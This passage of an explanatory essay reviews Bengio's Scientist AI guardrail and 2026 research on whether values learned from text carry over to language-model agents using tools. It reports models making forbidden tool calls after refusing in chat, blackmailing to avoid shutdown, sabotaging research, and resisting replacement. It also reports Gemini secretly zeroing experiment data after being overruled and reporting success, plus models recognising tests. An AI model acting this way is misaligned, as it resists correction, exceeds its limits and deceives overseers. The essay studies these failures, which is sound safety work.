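The designers choose H. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult normative question that they don't resolve, and add that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that H need not be perfect, because the choice affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. (Training does include questions about how likely H is, but it rewards accurate answers to them, not the avoidance of H.)

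Designers can write H in ordinary language, and the predictor can consider several readings of it. Suppose the rule is "don't damage Ana's clothes", and the predictor estimates a 30% chance that this includes shrinking a jumper by one size. If the cycle has a 90% chance of shrinking the jumper that much, it has a 27% chance of breaking the rule, and a guardrail with a 10% limit blocks it. But to estimate the 30%, the predictor has to work out what Ana minds, which is the original problem of learning her values from what she says and does.

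The proposal is more convincing for extreme harms. Bengio and colleagues' examples include a system that copies itself to an outside server or persuades its operators to turn off monitoring. People can agree to forbid these actions without a complete account of anyone's values. A robot that gradually gave Ana a taste for noodles would probably pass the same check, since each dinner is harmless and she enjoys most of them. The guardrail could therefore be better at preventing serious, irreversible harm than at stopping an agent from competently pursuing a goal that people do not share.

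LawZero acknowledges that the predictor is no "saint". It can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle, but it has no commitment to that principle.

### Putting the predictor inside an agent

Someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic points out that a program that only rates chess moves becomes a player once someone uses its ratings to choose moves. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another post, argues that an answer to "How can cancer be cured?" could include steps for building an agent.

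Bengio and colleagues agree that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor inside an agent. They want any goals to be placed in the scaffold, where people can audit them, and the guardrail to check each output. A malicious user could still remove the guardrail, and Bengio told Wiblin that the guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

Bengio also plans to build such an agent himself. It would decide what to do using the predictor's estimates of how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He expects similar mathematics to give this agent similar guarantees, but the 2026 paper leaves its safety to future work. If the agent chose the action with the highest estimate, it would tend to favour actions that the predictor overrates, just as the hospital picked the luckiest of twenty rare treatments. Its choices would also determine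 which situations it met next, including some where the predictor's estimates had never been tested.

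## Do the values language models take from text hold when the models act?

Companies already let language models act, without the separation that Bengio and colleagues recommend. A language model acts by making *tool calls*, pieces of structured text that a program carries out, for example by sending an email or moving money. Since tool calls are text, a model that has learned from text to protect people's privacy might keep protecting it when given tools. Several experiments from 2026 test whether this happens.

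### Which parts of training are passive

Pretraining is passive, because the model learns to predict text that others wrote. Developers sometimes follow it with *midtraining*, a shorter stage on documents chosen for a purpose. Midtraining is also passive, as is fine-tuning on example conversations, because the model learns from replies fixed in advance. Reinforcement learning is interactive, since the model learns from its own answers. But if it takes place only in chat, it doesn't train the model on the consequences of actions such as deleting a file.

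Other language models wrote most of the added documents specifically for these experiments. The documents include essays on how an AI should behave and stories about AIs that behave well. They differ from records of people living by their values. A year of footage shows Ana hanging up her jumpers but not why she does it, whereas a note above the dryer could give the reason in one line. It is useful that a model can learn values someone has written out for it, but this doesn't show that the model could have inferred them from the footage.

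### Refusing in words and acting anyway

The most direct tests give a model the same request with and without tools. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, simulated a bank that limits each transfer to $1,000 and forbids splitting larger payments to get around the limit. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke these rules, but with tools it broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one example, a model asked to move $2,000 refused in chat but sent $1,000 twice when it had tools.

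A smaller model, Mistral 7B, followed the rules on plain requests but broke them on 76% of ambiguous ones. The paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text, but its results show that Mistral gave bad advice in up to 18% of cases. Both models are now old, and the bank offered only one kind of task.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one run, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules but also called the tools that fetch and export the forbidden records. Even when the instructions told the models to check that every request was authorised, roughly 4,500 attempts to obtain forbidden data produced 219 such cases. Some of these may be less serious than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira judged a model's words by its last message, after all the tool calls. A model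 that fetched the records and then declined to pass them on would therefore also count.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, published in October, measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over. They took the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to a forbidden tool call when the model had tools:

| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call despite refusing in chat | Same, with neutral instructions | Same, with a safety reminder |
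|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R looks the safest mainly because it seldom used its tools. It made a call for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The requests with tools also named the tools to use, so their wording differed from the chat versions. A model that refuses one wording may accept another even in chat, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of wording from the effect of having tools. Still, the large differences between models and the strong effect of a reminder suggest that the gap isn't a fixed property of language models.

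Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with refusing. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when they had tools, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool, which would be a poor way to repair an agent.

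Training models on more written refusals sometimes makes them refuse harmful tool use too. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (October 2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. In three cases the refusals carried over to tools, and the models still made at least 94.9% of the calls they should have. The same training failed on other models. Qwen2.5-7B began repeating fragments of tool calls, while Granite and Mistral stopped using tools even for harmless requests.

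These failures show that good answers in chat are weak evidence about what a model will do with tools. But passive training may not be the cause, because developers also train many models interactively in chat.

### Why good examples were not enough

Anthropic ran into this problem with its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of the data used to train the Claude 4 models to be helpful and harmless was ordinary chat with no tool use, which had been enough for chatbots.

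The failures appeared in invented dilemmas. In the best known, the model handles a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail him. In two other tests, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce this misconduct by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. Its average misconduct rate on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

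They then used the same kind of dilemmas but had the AI in the transcripts discuss the ethics of its choice. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. One likely reason is that a transcript without an explanation doesn't show why the AI didn't blackmail someone. It may think blackmail is wrong, or it may not have noticed the opportunity. The explanation removes some of this ambiguity, as the words "because the box is larger" did for Hwang and colleagues' robots.

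The most surprising data set consisted of conversations in which a *user*, rather than the AI, was tempted to break a rule or escape oversight, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked about as well as 85 million tokens of the AI facing its own dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document describing the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, the misconduct rate was 19%.

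This is good evidence that values can carry over from fixed conversations to tool use. But it comes from one company's tests of its own models, and the better replies may have differed from the plain ones in more than their reasoning.

Training on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on that test more than its general conduct. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than later models did.

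### Documents that supply the reason

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation relies on what it learned in pretraining. A tense email about a shutdown resembles the opening of a science fiction story, and AIs in such stories often behave badly. In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this idea.

The researchers therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both reduced an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is a big improvement, but the model is still far from safe.

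Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence of such documents' effects in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same conversations, in which an AI preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

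The conversations, like Ana's laundry, didn't show which reason was behind the behaviour, but the documents stated it. This avoids the limits on inferring values from behaviour rather than overcoming them, because someone who already knows the right reason writes it down.

Li and colleagues then wrote a set of principles about self-preservation and pursuing goals, and tested two larger models as email agents facing replacement. All the fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges without tools.

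| Model | Misconduct without this training | Examples with written reasoning only | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

This is the clearest positive result, because all the added training was passive and the test required the models to use tools while handling a lot of text. The documents may matter less when there are many good examples. Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct with up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, whether or not it had been trained on the documents.

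Qwen2.5-32B was also less likely to reinterpret its own safety rules to justify doing harm when the documents explained the values behind those rules. It did so in 20% of cases when the documents contained only rules, 12% when they added more detailed rules, and 2% when they explained the values.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was documents in which an AI faces a risky choice and chooses well. That model picked the bad option in 9% of test questions, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary text. On questions from a textbook that had no matching documents in the training text, the figures were 6% and 40%.

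After the same fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two models picked the bad option 9% and 34% of the time. But every question described a scenario and offered two actions. The models were too weak to use tools, so the experiment shows only which action they would pick in a written question, not how they would act.

### When the documents made little difference

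OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, studied a stronger model that was trained on the same documents and did have tools. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs and a second copy on 230,000 documents about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, with no safety training.

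On the two-option questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than before. On most chat tests, the model that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model that had read neither. The agent tests gave the models opportunities to break rules in secret or to cheat on programming tasks that were impossible to do honestly. The three models did not differ significantly on average across these tests, and in some of them the model that had read about bad AIs behaved better than the one that had read about good AIs.

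Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied how easily later training can undo the effect of documents. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns shipping runs to crews. Under its charter, the clerk should choose among the qualified crews by fairness, starting with the crew that has had the fewest runs that year. Its other possible motive is to save money by picking the cheapest crew.

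One model was trained first on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice was later not the cheapest, the model still followed the charter 90% of the time. The examples were consistent with both following the charter and choosing the cheapest option, so the model's preference for the charter again came from the documents.

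The researchers repeated the training but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the clerk broke the charter by picking a cheaper crew. After this training, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The documents may have had more influence on the model than this result suggests, because the changed examples were the only ones that distinguished between the two motives. "Pick the cheapest" fitted all 8,192 examples and the charter fitted 98% of them, so switching improved the model's fit to the data. This is worrying because real training data contain mistakes of this kind. If a few hundred careless examples reward an agent for cutting corners, millions of words about honesty may not outweigh them.

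The change also did not show in chat answers about the charter. The model that now usually ignored the charter could still give its clauses correctly, and its answers favored rules over profit about as often as those of the model that obeyed it.

Baines and colleagues also tested the two of the charter's seven clauses that the fine-tuning examples did not cover. GLM-4.5-Air followed these clauses 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 26% and 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing an AI applying them. So part of the benefit came from examples inside the documents, which is a problem if the documents are meant to teach behaviour that nobody can demonstrate in advance.

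The clerk used no tools and chose crews in a single written answer, and the researchers usually ran each condition once. The results are therefore better evidence about how training stages interact than about how agents behave.

### Is safety harder to carry over than skill?

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behaviour is hard to carry over to new tasks partly because of what safety requires. Suppose a drone has to fly to a target. If nothing is in the way and the target moves a metre to the right, the best route changes only slightly. But if the drone must avoid a certain area, the same move may make it better to go round the other side of that area. The safe route changes more abruptly with the task, so examples from a few tasks are a worse guide to the next one.

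They make this precise with the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between a change in the best behaviour and the change in the task that caused it. Their theorem concerns simple systems in which the state x and the action u determine the next state as ax + bu, apart from disturbances, and acting costs ru². Safety here means coping with the worst disturbances. In one dimension and with a small enough positive a, the theorem implies

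safe constant ≥ unsafe constant / [a(2 + 4b²/r)]

If a is 0.1 and b²/r is 0.5, the best safe behaviour can change at least 2.5 times as sharply as the best unsafe behaviour. If a is 0.3, that minimum falls to 0.83, which is below 1 and so doesn't show that safety is harder. In simulations, though, the safe constant was always larger.

Slutzky and colleagues also trained a small language model, with about one billion parameters, to copy GPT-5.2 as it managed customer records in a simulated web browser. GPT-5.2 had safety rules in one version, such as notifying a user before saving personal information, and none in the other.

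| Teacher | Copying error on training tasks | Copying error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Without safety rules | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The copy of the careless teacher matched its teacher nearly as closely on new tasks as on old ones, while the copy of the careful teacher departed much further from its teacher on new tasks. These figures don't measure how much harm the copies did, but they support the worry that a system may carry its competence into new situations more easily than its values.

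Other results are more encouraging. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 simulated tasks in which a reasonable request carries a hidden risk. For example, the agent is asked to increase a patient's dose of a drug but isn't told by how much. Before any extra training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed the new dose and entered it. All 19 open models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, because they usually acted at the first opportunity.

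Plaut collected recorded attempts at these tasks from 27 models and trained four small models by DPO to prefer the safer attempts. On tasks they hadn't seen, they became much more careful, and Qwen now asked what the dose should be. Plaut then trained them to prefer the more helpful attempts, to see whether the caution would last. The measure was

share that persists = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

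Here S_safe and S_help are the safety scores after only one kind of training, and S_both is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. If S_safe were 2.6, S_help 1.4 and S_both 2.41, for instance, the share would be 1.01/1.2, or 84%. Plaut's average was also 84%. When helpfulness training came first, safety training removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

This result shows that passive training on records of agents using tools can make models more careful on new tasks if the records contain the right kind of behaviour. It isn't evidence that values carry over from text to action, because the records already showed agents acting. Carefulness may be easier to learn than Slutzky and colleagues' task because a single habit, checking the facts and asking before acting, suits many situations.

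But the caution made the models less helpful, and training for safety and helpfulness together didn't avoid the trade-off. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo much.

### Asking a model what it values

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values such as security, tradition and achievement. The models then chose between courses of action in thousands of everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts. The values they reported in the questionnaire correlated only weakly with those reflected in their choices, at about 0.3. The correlation was about 0.4 for 47 people who did the same, so models are not unusual in this respect.

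Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values a model said it would encourage with those another model detected in its advice. They expected agreement to rise if the model reasoned first, but it fell in three of four models. For GPT-4o, it fell from 0.45 to 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the disagreement between stated and detected values may come from the scoring, which treated the model as neutral about any value its advice didn't mention, even though a short reply can leave out many things its writer cares about.

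Neither study gave the models tools. Both studies show that a model's stated values can be poor predictors even of the other text it writes, so they are an even weaker basis for predicting what an agent will do.

### Why the results disagree

The studies of added documents seem to contradict one another, but they differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Added documents | Training afterwards | Test furthest from training | Effect of the documents |
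|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Explanations of a set of principles | Chats that follow those principles | Email agent facing replacement | Large |
| Kutasov and colleagues | The constitution, and stories | Mostly general chats | Blackmail | Large |
| Tice and colleagues | AIs choosing well in risky scenarios | Chats and comparisons, some about safety | Two-option questions | Large |
| OpenAI | The same as Tice and colleagues | Reasoning, mathematics and code | Agents that can cheat or hide rule-breaking | None on average |
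| Baines and colleagues | A charter for clerks | Examples of the clerk's task | Charter against profit | Large but fragile |

Differences in how closely the tests resemble the training documents explain much of the disagreement between OpenAI and Tice and colleagues. Both used the same documents and agree about the two-option questions, which closely resemble those documents. The effect of the training faded when OpenAI tested the models in conversations and then as agents.

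This can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues found a large effect on agents. Their documents explained principles, and the chats that followed put those principles into practice. Neither stage alone came close to matching the effect of both together. OpenAI used only the first stage, with a different kind of document, so its result doesn't contradict theirs.

Later training seems to preserve values learned from documents when it rewards them, and to weaken them when another motive earns the same reward. When Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward harmless behaviour, the benefit of the documents survived. Baines and colleagues instead rewarded choices that fitted both the charter and a profit motive. In a version without written reasoning, the advantage from reading about the charter was only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after ordinary fine-tuning.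 When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheaper crew anyway.

The models also differ, from a 6.9-billion-parameter model in Tice and colleagues' experiment to Anthropic's much more capable systems. To find out which difference matters most, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by training OpenAI's model with Li and colleagues' method.

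### Did the models recognise the tests?

A model may behave differently, perhaps better, if it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI did not control for this, and suggests that documents about AI safety could make tests easier to recognise. That might help explain why reading about bad AIs sometimes improved behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues' experimental models finished pretraining before the blackmail scenarios became public, so they can't have read about them, but the dramatic emails could still have made them suspect a test.

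In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures after developers had made progress on reducing blackmail, and looked at how often models said they suspected a test. In one scenario, a research agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's capacity for introspection, and its team has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros in some runs, and in one of them reported that everything had gone well.

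Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Its output mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs. Secret sabotage occurred in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to tell whether suspicion of a test affected its behaviour. Such suspicion may also be absent from a model's output. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 acted secretly, in one run, but many openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission. Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario to bring out such failures, so the rates don't predict how often the failures would occur in ordinary work.

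Gemini argued that the experiment was wrong and then acted on that view against the people it worked for, so its values did carry over from words to actions. If a model's values are mistaken, or leave out respect for other people's decisions, acting on them more reliably makes the model more dangerous.

All these tests were also short and simulated, so they couldn't show what happens when an agent's actions gradually change its situation or the people around it. None of the researchers trained a model only on records of how people live and then gave it tools. The best results so far for language models come from training in which a person or another model has already put the right values into words.
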